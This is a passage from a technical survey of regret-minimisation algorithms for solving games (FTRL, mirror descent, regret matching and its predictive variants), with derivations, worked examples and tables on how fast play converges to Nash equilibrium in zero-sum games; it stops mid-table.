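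Some other regularisers, like entropy, give a regret bound that depends on the number of actions $m$ only through a logarithm, but the Euclidean regulariser does not. Orabona compares multiplicative weights, which uses entropy, with projected gradient descent, which uses the Euclidean regulariser. If all actions have payoffs of similar size in each round, the entropy bound is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{m / \ln m}$. If only one action has a nonzero payoff in each round, the Euclidean bound is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

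These worst-case guarantees do not predict which algorithm solves games faster. Farina notes that RM and RM+ tend to outperform multiplicative weights in practice, despite their weaker bounds.

### One step in the running game

Suppose again that Row and Column both start with uniform play. Against Column's uniform strategy, Row's first action earns 1/2 and the second earns 0. With a learning rate of 1, multiplicative weights gives the first action a probability of

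$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{0}} \approx 0.62$$

in round two. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability is only about 0.51.

If every payoff in the game is ten times larger, the first action earns 5 instead of 1/2, and at a learning rate of 1 its probability in round two is about 0.99 instead of 0.62. The scaling leaves the equilibrium unchanged but changes how the algorithm plays. Dividing the learning rate by ten would restore the original 0.62, because the probability depends only on the product of learning rate and payoff.

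RM plays the first action with certainty in round two at either scale, because rescaling the payoffs does not change its strategies. Its first step in this game is more extreme than any of the steps above, but RM can be run without knowing the payoff scale.

RM is scale-invariant without modification, and FTRL can be made so by computing its learning rate from the payoffs observed so far. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the learning rate is ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) construct a version of multiplicative weights that uses this approach in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*.

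### Mirror descent

FTRL recomputes the strategy from the whole history of payoffs. Online mirror descent instead starts from the current strategy and adjusts it using only the latest payoffs:

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \left\{ \sum_a x(a)\, u^t(a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_\psi(x \,\|\, x^t) \right\}.$$

The penalty $D_\psi(x \,\|\, x^t)$, called the Bregman divergence, measures how far $x$ is from the current strategy $x^t$. It is the height of $\psi$ at $x$ above the tangent plane to $\psi$ at $x^t$. With the Euclidean regulariser, it is half the squared distance between the two strategies, and mirror descent becomes ordinary projected gradient ascent, which adds $\eta u^t$ to the current strategy and projects the result back onto the probability distributions.

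For the entropy regulariser, the update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta u^t(a)}$ and rescales. This is multiplicative weights, so FTRL and mirror descent coincide here. More generally, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) state in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that the two methods are equivalent when the learning rate is constant and the regulariser is Legendre. The slope of a Legendre regulariser becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, so the strategy never reaches the boundary.

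With the Euclidean regulariser, strategies do reach the boundary, and FTRL and mirror descent can then behave very differently. Suppose again that a player's two actions pay (0, 1) for 100 rounds and (1, 0) afterwards, now with a learning rate of 0.1. Both methods start from uniform play and drop the first action after ten rounds. When the payoffs change, the second action's total payoff is 100 higher than the first's, so FTRL gives the first action no probability until 91 rounds after the change. Mirror descent stores only the current strategy, (0, 1), so it gives the first action a probability of 0.05 one round after the change and a probability of 1 after 20.

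Multiplicative weights is also a form of mirror descent, but it is as slow as FTRL in this example. After the first 100 rounds, the first action's probability is about 0.00005. This probability preserves the same information as the totals, so it takes another 100 rounds to return to 1/2. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this kind of inertia can make FTRL exponentially slow in potential games.

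Even with the entropy regulariser, FTRL and mirror descent differ when the learning rate changes over time. FTRL applies the newest rate to all past payoffs, while mirror descent applies to each payoff the rate from its own round. Orabona notes that the usual regret bound for mirror descent with entropy then becomes useless, but FTRL's does not.

Mirror descent and FTRL also differ under stricter definitions of regret, which compare the player with alternatives that depend on the player's current strategy. Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet (2026), in *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, construct one such alternative against which mirror descent has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, while FTRL's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

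### How FTRL and mirror descent produce regret matching

RM and RM+ differ in a similar way to FTRL and mirror descent in the last example. RM keeps large negative totals and so reacts slowly when payoffs change, whereas RM+ discards those totals. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, show that RM is FTRL and RM+ is mirror descent, both applied to a choice other than the choice of strategy.

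That choice is the half-space in Blackwell's method. A vector $\theta$ with no negative entries describes the half-space, and the strategy that keeps the new regrets inside it is $\theta$ divided by the sum of its entries. A learning algorithm can therefore determine the strategy by choosing $\theta$.

Let the payoff for choosing $\theta^t$ in round $t$ be $\sum_a \theta^t(a)\, g^t(a)$, where $g^t$ is the vector of new regrets. This payoff is always zero, because the new regrets average to zero under the player's strategy. Always choosing the vector with 1 for action $a$ and 0 elsewhere would have earned $r^T(a)$, the player's total regret for that action. An algorithm with low regret in choosing $\theta$ therefore gives the player low regret in the game.

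Now apply FTRL to the choice of $\theta$, with the Euclidean regulariser. The entries of $\theta$ do not have to add up to one, so each can be maximised separately:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\theta \ge 0} \left\{ \sum_a \theta(a)\, r^t(a) - \frac{1}{2\eta} \sum_a \theta(a)^2 \right\} = \eta\,[r^t]_+.$$

Dividing by the sum of the entries cancels $\eta$ and leaves each action with probability proportional to its positive total regret, which is RM.

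Mirror descent with the same regulariser starts from $\theta = 0$ and makes the update

$$\theta^{t+1} = \left[\theta^t + \eta\, g^t\right]_+.$$

This is the RM+ update scaled by $\eta$, so $\theta^{t+1} = \eta q^t$, where $q^t$ are the RM+ totals. The learning rate cancels again when the player computes the strategy. Resetting negative totals, which Tammelin introduced as a practical improvement, is the projection step of mirror descent.

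The cancellation also explains why RM works without tuning. The regret bound for choosing $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|g^t\|^2,$$

with Orabona's constant in the second term. Since $\eta$ has no effect on play, the bound holds for every value of $\eta$ at once, including the best value in hindsight. That value gives $\sqrt{\sum_t \|g^t\|^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{mT}$ when payoffs have range 1. This is the same bound that the right-angle argument gives.

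Earlier work had linked RM to standard optimisation methods less directly. In 2015, Kevin Waugh and Drew Bagnell showed that RM is equivalent to dual averaging, an offline relative of FTRL, but only with special step sizes whose validity depended on RM's own guarantee. The equivalence shown by Farina and colleagues needs no special step sizes. It is also exact, unlike Zhang and colleagues' approximate comparison between RM+ and gradient steps on the strategy.

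Despite the equivalence, RM does not inherit the logarithmic bound of multiplicative weights, because that bound depends on using entropy directly on the strategies and RM uses a Euclidean regulariser on half-spaces. Whether FTRL or mirror descent performs better also depends on the setting. In earlier experiments by Farina and colleagues, FTRL usually did better when both were applied directly to strategies. On half-spaces, FTRL gives RM and mirror descent gives RM+, which is much faster.

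### Optimism

FTRL's second cost comes from choosing a strategy before seeing the round's payoffs. A forecast of those payoffs can reduce it. Optimistic FTRL, which some papers call predictive FTRL, adds a forecast $\hat{u}^{t+1}$ to the totals:

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \left\{ \sum_a x(a) \left(U^t(a) + \hat{u}^{t+1}(a)\right) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \psi(x) \right\}.$$

The usual forecast is that the next payoffs will equal the latest ones, $\hat{u}^{t+1} = u^t$. The latest payoffs then count twice in the next strategy, but only temporarily, because the forecast is not added to the stored totals. In the running game with a learning rate of 1, Row's first action has a total of 1/2 after round one and a forecast of another 1/2, so its probability in round two is about 0.73, compared with 0.62 without optimism.

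For the entropy regulariser, the regret bound in Farina and colleagues' paper becomes

$$R^T \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|u^t(a) - \hat{u}^t(a)\right|^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|x^{t+1} - x^t\|_1^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The second term now depends on the errors in the forecasts instead of the size of the payoffs. If the forecasts are perfect, the regret stays below a constant. If they are wrong every round, as in the alternating example, a suitable learning rate still keeps the regret in the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

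The simple forecast works well in self-play because a player's payoffs change between rounds only when the other players change their strategies, and a small learning rate keeps those changes small. A player's movement causes forecast errors for the others, but it also lowers that player's own regret bound through the negative third term. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) uses this property to prove faster convergence in self-play than the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$, for optimistic mirror descent as well as FTRL.

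Farina and colleagues apply optimism to the choice of half-space too, which gives predictive versions of RM and RM+. With the latest payoffs as the forecast, predictive RM+ adds the latest regrets to the totals a second time before computing the next strategy:

$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto \left[q^t(a) + g^t(a)\right]_+.$$

The learning rate cancels here as well, so the predictive versions also need no tuning. Their regret is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the sum of squared errors in the predicted regrets. But their bound lacks the negative term for movement, so the argument for faster convergence with optimistic FTRL does not apply to them.

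## How quickly do average strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by the number of rounds, so regret bounds for regret matching (RM) and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) give rates of convergence. This connection goes back to work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1999.

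### From regret to the Nash gap

Let $x^t$ and $y^t$ be Row's and Column's strategies in round $t$, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be their averages over $T$ rounds. Row's expected payoff is $u(x, y)$, so Column's is $-u(x, y)$. The two regrets are

$$R_1^T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, y^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x^t, y^t), \qquad R_2^T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} -u(x^t, b) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x^t, y^t).$$

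When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually obtained cancel. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so an action's total payoff against $y^1, \dots, y^T$ is $T$ times its payoff against the average $\bar{y}$. Therefore

$$\frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T} = \max_a u(a, \bar{y}) - \min_b u(\bar{x}, b).$$

The right-hand side is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. Row could gain $\max_a u(a, \bar{y}) - u(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, Column could gain $u(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) - \min_b u(\bar{x}, b)$, and the $u(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ terms cancel in the sum. Farina states the result as an upper bound, but the proof gives an equality, as Zhang and colleagues note.

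We can check this on the first two rounds of RM in the running game. Row plays uniformly and then plays the first action, while Column plays uniformly and then plays the second. After round two, Row's regret is 7/4 and Column's is 1/4, so the gap should be $(7/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1$. The average strategies are (3/4, 1/4) for Row and (1/4, 3/4) for Column. Row's best reply to Column's average earns 1/2, and Column's best reply to Row's average holds Row to −1/2, so the gap is 1, as expected. Uniform play had a gap of 1/2, so the gap can grow before it shrinks.

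Only the sum of the two players' regrets matters for the Nash gap. One player's regret can be negative, but the other's must then be positive and at least as large in magnitude, because the gap cannot be negative.

### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

With $m$ actions per player and payoffs of range $L$, RM and RM+ give each player regret of at most $L\sqrt{mT}$, so the gap is at most $2L\sqrt{m/T}$. To guarantee a gap of 0.01, RM needs 720,000 rounds in the running game, where $m = 2$ and $L = 3$, and 840,000 in a game with 21 actions per player and payoffs of range 1. Multiplicative weights with the best fixed learning rate needs about 124,800 and 60,900 rounds respectively. These figures are four times those for an average regret of 0.01, because the two players' regrets add up and the bound on average regret shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. At that rate, each further decimal digit of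 accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds.

These bounds assume a worst-case opponent. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the same algorithm, and a proof can use that.

### How optimistic FTRL reaches order 1/T

Optimistic FTRL uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan showed in 2013 that this kind of optimism shrinks the gap in proportion to $1/T$. Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues then identified the property behind the result in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* and called it "regret bounded by variation in utilities" (RVU). An algorithm has this property if its regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of how much its payoffs vary from round to round, minus a multiple of how much its strategy changes.

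The bound that Farina and colleagues give for the entropy regulariser has this form. With the latest payoffs as the forecast, it reads

$$R_1^T \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |u^t(a) - u^{t-1}(a)|^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|x^t - x^{t-1}\|_1^2.$$

Here $u^t(a)$ is what Row's action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, with $u^0 = 0$. Row's payoffs vary only because Column's strategy moves. If Column shifts probability by $\|y^t - y^{t-1}\|_1$ in total, half of that amount leaves some actions and half arrives at others, so none of Row's payoffs can change by more than $\frac{L}{2}\|y^t - y^{t-1}\|_1$. From the second round on, Row's forecast errors therefore add at most

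$$\frac{\eta L^2}{4} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|y^t - y^{t-1}\|_1^2$$

to Row's regret. Column's bound contains the same sum with a factor of $-1/(4\eta)$. If $\eta \le 1/L$, the negative term is at least as large as the positive one, and the two cancel when we add the regrets. Column's forecast errors cancel against Row's movement in the same way.

The remaining terms do not grow with $T$. If $\eta = 1/L$ and payoffs are centred so that none exceeds $L/2$ in absolute value, the two regularisation terms sum to $2L \ln m$ and the errors in the first round add at most $L/2$. The gap is then at most $L(2 \ln m + 1/2)/T$, which is 0.01 after about 566 rounds in the running game.

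The table gives the guarantees for 21 actions per player and payoffs of range 1.

| Algorithm | Bound on the gap | Rounds for 0.01 | Rounds for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM and RM+ | $2\sqrt{m/T}$ | 840,000 | 84 million |
| Multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{2 \ln m / T}$ | 60,900 | 6.1 million |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | $(2 \ln m + 1/2)/T$ | 659 | 6,590 |

In the worst case, no algorithm that outputs plain averages converges faster than order $1/T$. The optimistic version needs a learning rate $\eta \le 1/L$, so one has to know the range of the payoffs to choose it. A rate far below $1/L$ makes the constant $2 \ln m / \eta$ correspondingly large.

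### Why the argument fails for regret matching

Predictive RM+ applies the same optimism to RM+ by playing in proportion to the positive part of $q^t + g^t$, the stored totals with the latest regrets counted a second time. Farina and colleagues, who introduced it, asked whether it could match the $1/T$ rate of optimistic FTRL or whether its less stable updates would prevent that.

Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regret Matching+* that RM+ and predictive RM+ can be unstable. When the regret totals are small, a slight change in them can move the strategy a long way. The paper constructs payoff sequences on which both algorithms keep switching between (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). A player who does this may have little regret, but the opponent's payoffs jump every round, so the opponent's forecasts are useless.

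Under plain RM+, the vector of totals at least never gets shorter, because the new regrets are at a right angle to it. Prediction removes this protection. The new regrets are now at a right angle to the predicted vector $q^t + g^t$. If no entry is reset to zero, this gives $q^t \cdot g^{t+1} = -g^t \cdot g^{t+1}$ (the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up), and so

$$\|q^{t+1}\|^2 - \|q^t\|^2 = \|g^{t+1}\|^2 - 2\, g^t \cdot g^{t+1}.$$

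When the new regrets are close to the previous ones, the right-hand side is negative. Accurate forecasts therefore shorten the regret vector, which makes the strategy more sensitive to the next forecast error.

For example, suppose a player has totals (2, 2), and its latest payoffs were (1, 0) and its latest regrets (1/2, −1/2). The predicted vector is (2.5, 1.5), so the player uses the first action with probability 5/8. If the payoffs are (1, 0) again, the new regrets are (3/8, −5/8), the totals become (2.375, 1.375), and their squared length falls from 8 to 7.53.

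This can spoil the rate in a very small game. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues found a zero-sum game with three actions per player and Row payoffs

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in which one player's vector shrinks under predictive RM+. When Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on it with simultaneous updates, the gap of the averages fell only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

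### Keeping the regret vector long

Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues proposed two fixes: restarting the algorithm, and keeping the vector of totals out of a region near zero. Both keep the sum of the regrets below a constant, which gives a gap of order $1/T$. But the size of that region is measured in units of payoff, so the player must once again choose a parameter, and the algorithm is no longer scale-invariant. Zhang and colleagues add that the smoother play also makes the algorithm slower in practice.

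Their own repair, increasing-regret predictive RM+, needs no parameter. Each round has three steps.

1. The player adds the forecast payoffs to the totals, then subtracts the same number $\gamma$ from every entry. The value of $\gamma$ is the one that leaves the positive part of the result exactly as long as the old vector of totals.
2. The player chooses actions in proportion to the positive entries.
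3. After seeing the real payoffs, the player computes the forecast error for each action, subtracts the average error under the strategy just played, adds the result to the vector from step 1, and resets negative entries to zero.

Suppose the totals are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the forecast is (2, 0). Adding the forecast gives (5, 4), and subtracting $\gamma = 1$ gives (4, 3), which again has length 5. The probability of the first action rises from 3/7 to 4/7. If the forecast is right, the totals stay at (4, 3). If the payoffs are (0, 2) instead, the totals become (2.29, 5.29) and the length grows to 5.76. The vector lengthens only when a forecast is wrong, and the added length makes later steps smaller.

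Zhang and colleagues derive the first step from plain RM+ by feeding it the forecast in $K$ equal pieces. Each piece moves the vector at a right angle to its current direction, so it adds only its own squared length to the vector's squared length. These $K$ additions are each of order $1/K^2$, so their sum vanishes as $K$ grows, and in the limit the vector turns without getting longer.

The regret of this algorithm is at most

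$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|e^t\|^2} - \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|q^{t-1}\|\, \|x^t - \tilde{x}^t\|^2,$$

where $e^t$ is the vector of adjusted forecast errors from step 3 and $\tilde{x}^t$ is the strategy the player would have used without a forecast. The factor $\|q^{t-1}\|$ shows why length matters. It plays the part of $1/\eta$ in the FTRL bound, and if it could shrink towards zero, the negative term would lose its force.

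The negative term measures the step from $\tilde{x}^t$ to $x^t$, not the step from one round's strategy to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute payoffs twice per round so that the cancellation works. The players first evaluate the game at $\tilde{x}^t$ and $\tilde{y}^t$ and use the results as forecasts, which is called an extra-gradient step. Row's forecast errors then come entirely from Column's step from $\tilde{y}^t$ to $y^t$, which Column's negative term measures. If $P^2$ is the sum of all these squared steps for both players, the sum of the regrets is at most $c(1 + P) - \beta P^2$ for some positive constants $c$ and $\beta$. Since that sum cannot be negative, $P$ is bounded, so both regrets stay below a constant and the gap is of order $1/T$.

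Whether one evaluation per round would do remained open for a year. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, proved that it does. When the forecast is simply the last round's payoffs, the bound above says nothing about the step from the strategy just played, $x^t$, to the next starting point, $\tilde{x}^{t+1}$. Sullins and Kash show that the squared length of this step is at most

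$$2(1 + \sqrt{m})^2\, \frac{\|q^t\| - \|q^{t-1}\|}{\|q^t\|}.$$

A player can therefore take a large step only in a round when their vector of totals grows by a substantial fraction. This growth comes from the opponent's steps, and the longer both vectors are, the less each player's movement can lengthen the other's vector. The growth therefore dies out and the regrets stay bounded. The proof also covers counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs one learner per decision point in a sequential game, but only if the game has an equilibrium in which each player gives positive probability to their own moves leading to every one of their decision points.

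A gap of order $1/T$ can still take many rounds to become small, because the constant depends on the game. Zhang and colleagues could not show that this constant grows only polynomially with the number of actions. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an upper bound on the length of the vectors, which is about 3,620 for each player in the running game. Regret cannot exceed this length, so a gap of 0.01 is guaranteed after about 724,000 rounds, slightly more than the 720,000 for plain RM. Li and Huang call their constants loose, and real runs should need far fewer rounds. So far, the new theorems improve on the old guarantees only at high accuracy, because dividing the target gap by ten multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by ten instead of a hundred.

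### Alternating updates

Most solvers based on RM update the players one after another. Row plays $x^t$, Column updates in response to it and chooses $y^t$, and Row then updates in response to $y^t$. Tammelin used this order in CFR+, and it has been standard since. It lets the players react to each other sooner. In the running game under RM+, Column switches to the first action with probability 8/9 in round two, whereas with simultaneous updates Column plays the second action until round four.

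Alternation breaks the identity between regret and the gap. Row's regret compares actions with playing $x^t$ against $y^t$, but Column observes $x^t$ while still using $y^{t-1}$. The payoffs obtained no longer cancel, and instead

$$T \times \text{gap} = R_1^T + R_2^T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(x^t, y^t) - u(x^t, y^{t-1}) \right].$$

Each bracket is the change in Row's payoff when Column updates. If Column's update always improves Column's payoff against $x^t$, the brackets are negative or zero and the old bound still holds. RM+ has this property because adding an action's new regret to its total moves probability towards actions that have just done better than average. Neil Burch, Matej Moravčík and Martin Schmid proved the $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee for alternating RM+ in 2019.

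Predictive RM+ does not have the property. The player with totals (2, 2) above used the first action with probability 0.625 because of a forecast of (1, 0). If the payoffs turn out to be (0.1, 0), the next probability is only 0.525, even though the first action was again the better one. The forecast overstated the first action's advantage, and after correcting for this the player does slightly worse against the payoffs just seen than with the previous strategy.

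Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, restore the cancellation by changing the definition of regret. Under alternation, both $x^t$ and $x^{t+1}$ face $y^t$, so they charge Row for both:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ 2u(a, y^t) - u(x^t, y^t) - u(x^{t+1}, y^t) \right].$$

With the matching definition for Column, the two alternating regrets sum to $2T$ times the gap, to within the range of the payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues require an RVU-like bound on each player's alternating regret, with a constant, a positive term for variation in payoffs and a negative term for movement. If both players' algorithms satisfy this condition with suitable constants, the gap is of order $1/T$. Increasing-regret predictive RM+ satisfies it, which gives another proof of Sullins and Kash's result for alternating updates.

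### Halving the prediction

The condition also led Nguyen and colleagues to a simpler algorithm. It stores the same totals as RM+ but adds only half of the latest regrets when predicting:

$$x^{t+1}(a) \propto \left[q^t(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^t(a)\right]_+.$$

Under alternating updates, this half-prediction RM+ has a gap of order $1/T$ in every finite two-player zero-sum game. It does not require computing $\gamma$, and the vector of totals may get shorter.

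To see what is special about one half, replace it by a general multiplier $\lambda$. Setting aside resets to zero again, the squared length of the totals changes in each round by

$$\|g^{t+1}\|^2 - 2\lambda\, g^t \cdot g^{t+1} = (1 - 2\lambda)\|g^{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|g^{t+1}\|^2 - \|g^t\|^2\right) + \lambda\|g^{t+1} - g^t\|^2.$$

Over many rounds, the middle term telescopes, leaving only its first and last values. The final term is small when the regrets change little. The first term lengthens the vector every round if $\lambda$ is below one half, even when the forecasts are nearly perfect. If $\lambda$ is above one half, the first term shortens the vector and can drive it towards zero. At exactly one half, the first term disappears, and the length depends only on how much the regrets change.

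The player with totals (2, 2) shows the difference in a single round with a correct forecast of (1, 0).

| Multiplier | Probability of first action | Squared length before | Squared length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (RM+) | 0.50 | 8 | 8.50 |
| 1/2 (half prediction) | 0.56 | 8 | 8.01 |
| 1 (predictive RM+) | 0.63 | 8 | 7.53 |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that one half is the only fixed multiplier that satisfies their condition on every bounded sequence of payoffs. For larger multipliers, they construct payoffs that shrink by a constant factor from one block of rounds to the next. The vector of totals shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between its entries repeat and the strategy cycles forever, even though the payoffs eventually hardly vary. The idea came from a conversation with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For smaller multipliers, they construct payoffs whose total squared variation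 grows only like $\log T$ while the alternating regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. With a multiplier of 1/3, this takes at least 26 actions.

The uniqueness result concerns the condition, not convergence itself. An opponent running the same algorithm may never produce such payoffs, so another multiplier could still reach $1/T$ in self-play. Full prediction appears to do so in one game that Nguyen and colleagues examined. They also found a game with 177,702 actions per player in which the gap falls only like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over a billion rounds with a multiplier of 1/3, but like $1/T$ with one half. The proof for half prediction covers only alternating updates. With simultaneous updates, half prediction's ordinary regret bound gives $1/\sqrt{T}$.

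### Weighting later rounds more heavily

A plain average weights every round equally, so poor early strategies remain in it. Even if both players reached an exact equilibrium after 100 rounds and stayed there, the first 100 strategies would still make up a tenth of the average after 1,000 rounds. Their share would shrink only in proportion to $1/T$.

Solvers therefore give later rounds more weight. CFR+ weights round $t$ by $t$, and Farina and colleagues weight it by $t^2$ in their tests of predictive RM+. After 1,000 rounds, the first 100 receive about 1% of the total weight under linear weighting and 0.1% under quadratic weighting. Nguyen and colleagues use a recent scheme called HS30, which raises $t$ to a power that falls from 30 to 25 during the run. It puts about 94% of the weight on the last tenth of the rounds, so the average is close to the players' current strategies.

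The weights change only what the solver outputs, not how the players learn. With simultaneous updates, the identity between regret and the gap still holds if we multiply each round's regrets by its weight and divide by the total weight. Weighted regret also stays small for RM+. Because resets can only raise a total, the regret that an action accumulates from any round $s$ to the end is at most its final total, which is at most $L\sqrt{mT}$. Weighting round $t$ by $t$ is the same as adding up the regrets over $T$ such stretches, one starting in each round. Weighted regret is therefore at most $T \cdot L\sqrt{mT}$, and dividing by the total weight of $T(T+1)/2$ gives just under $2L\sqrt{m/T}$ per player.

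Linear weights double the bound for plain averages, quadratic weights roughly triple it, and HS30 multiplies it by about 26, because a worst-case opponent can concentrate the damage in the rounds that count most. Heavy weighting helps when play improves over time, as it usually does in self-play. The argument for these bounds fails under plain RM, since an action with a very negative total regret can accumulate a lot of regret late in a run before its total becomes positive. For increasing-regret predictive RM+ with simultaneous updates, the final totals stay below a constant, so linear or quadratic weights preserve the order $1/T$.

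### Which variants still lack a proof

The next table gives the best proven rates for plain averages.

| Version of RM+ | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| One-third prediction | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | none |
| Half prediction | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | $1/T$ |
| Full prediction (predictive RM+) | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | none |
| Increasing-regret, one evaluation per round | $1/T$ | $1/T$ |

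The most important gap is that nobody has proved that the average strategies of alternating predictive RM+ converge at any rate, even in games that fit in a single payoff table. Inside CFR, this algorithm has given the best published results on most benchmark games outside poker, and it is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Convergence is also unproved for one-third prediction, which Meng and colleagues use in a solver called SAPCFR+. In both cases, each player's regret still grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, but under alternation that does not control the extra sum of brackets.

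Nguyen and colleagues point out that papers on new versions of CFR, including those that discount old regrets, often report experiments with alternating updates but prove theorems about simultaneous ones. This mismatch poses little practical risk to a solver's user, who can directly compute the Nash gap of a finished strategy in any game of moderate size. A proof matters more when the game is too large for that check, or when someone has to decide in advance how long to run the solver.

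## Do the players' current strategies also settle down in zero-sum games?

The players' average strategies can approach equilibrium while their current strategies (the "last iterate") keep changing forever. Convergence of the current strategies matters in practice because a solver that outputs averages must store and update a second copy of every strategy, and the averages still include poor early play. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging may not be possible at all with neural networks.

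### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Suppose both players run multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.5, and Row starts with a bias towards heads. Let $p$ and $q$ be Row's and Column's probabilities of heads.

| Round | Row's $p$ | Column's $q$ | $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ |
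|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.030 |
| 13 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.017 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.009 |

The current strategies circle the equilibrium and move away from it. Their Nash gap rises from 0.40 in round 1 to 1.24 in round 16. But the average strategies over those 16 rounds are 0.505 for Row and 0.573 for Column, with a gap of only 0.16.

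The average strategies do well because the swings in the current strategies cancel out. At this learning rate, Row's log-odds of heads, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change by $2q - 1$ each round. Whenever the log-odds return to an earlier value, Column's probability of heads, $q$, must have averaged exactly $\frac{1}{2}$ over the rounds between.

The last column of the table shows why play moves outward. If the players updated continuously instead of in separate rounds, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ would stay constant, and their log-odds would trace a closed curve around the equilibrium. Each actual update moves a short distance along the tangent to this curve, so it ends slightly outside. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not reverse it.

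Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that continuous-time FTRL is Poincaré recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This cycling occurs with any standard regulariser, even if the two players use different ones.

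The proof works with differences in accumulated payoffs, which determine the strategies. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of these differences, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity, which for matching pennies is a function of the product above, keeps the trajectories from escaping to infinity. Together, these properties imply recurrence.

In games without such an equilibrium, play first moves towards the actions that equilibria use and then keeps shifting among them. It can converge only if the game's equilibrium is unique and pure. Low regret does not guarantee convergence. In continuous time, each player's average regret falls in proportion to $1/t$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{t}$, even while the strategies keep cycling.

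### RM+ and predictive RM+ can also fail

Cai and colleagues tested versions of RM+ on the game with three actions per player in which predictive RM+ loses its $1/T$ rate. In the game's only equilibrium, one player chooses the actions with probabilities (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) and the other with probabilities (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). Only alternating predictive RM+ converged. With RM+, alternating RM+ and predictive RM+, the current strategies still had a gap of around 0.1 after 100,000 rounds.

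These results are numerical and do not prove divergence. Cai and colleagues prove that RM+ converges when the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. Such an equilibrium is always pure, and they do not expect one to exist in practice. The current strategies in CFR+ have sometimes done better than the average strategies in poker, so failure in one small game does not mean they will fail in every game.

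### The cost of remembering every payoff

Optimism stops the outward drift. With a small enough learning rate, the current strategies of optimistic multiplicative weights converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but the known bounds on their speed contain a game-dependent constant that can be arbitrarily large. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which is optimistic mirror descent with the Euclidean regulariser, has a better guarantee, since its gap shrinks on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

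*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) proved that optimistic FTRL with a fixed learning rate cannot have a guarantee of this kind. The counterexample has two actions per player and a small parameter $\delta > 0$. The table shows what Row pays Column.

| | Column: first action | Column: second action |
|---|---|---|
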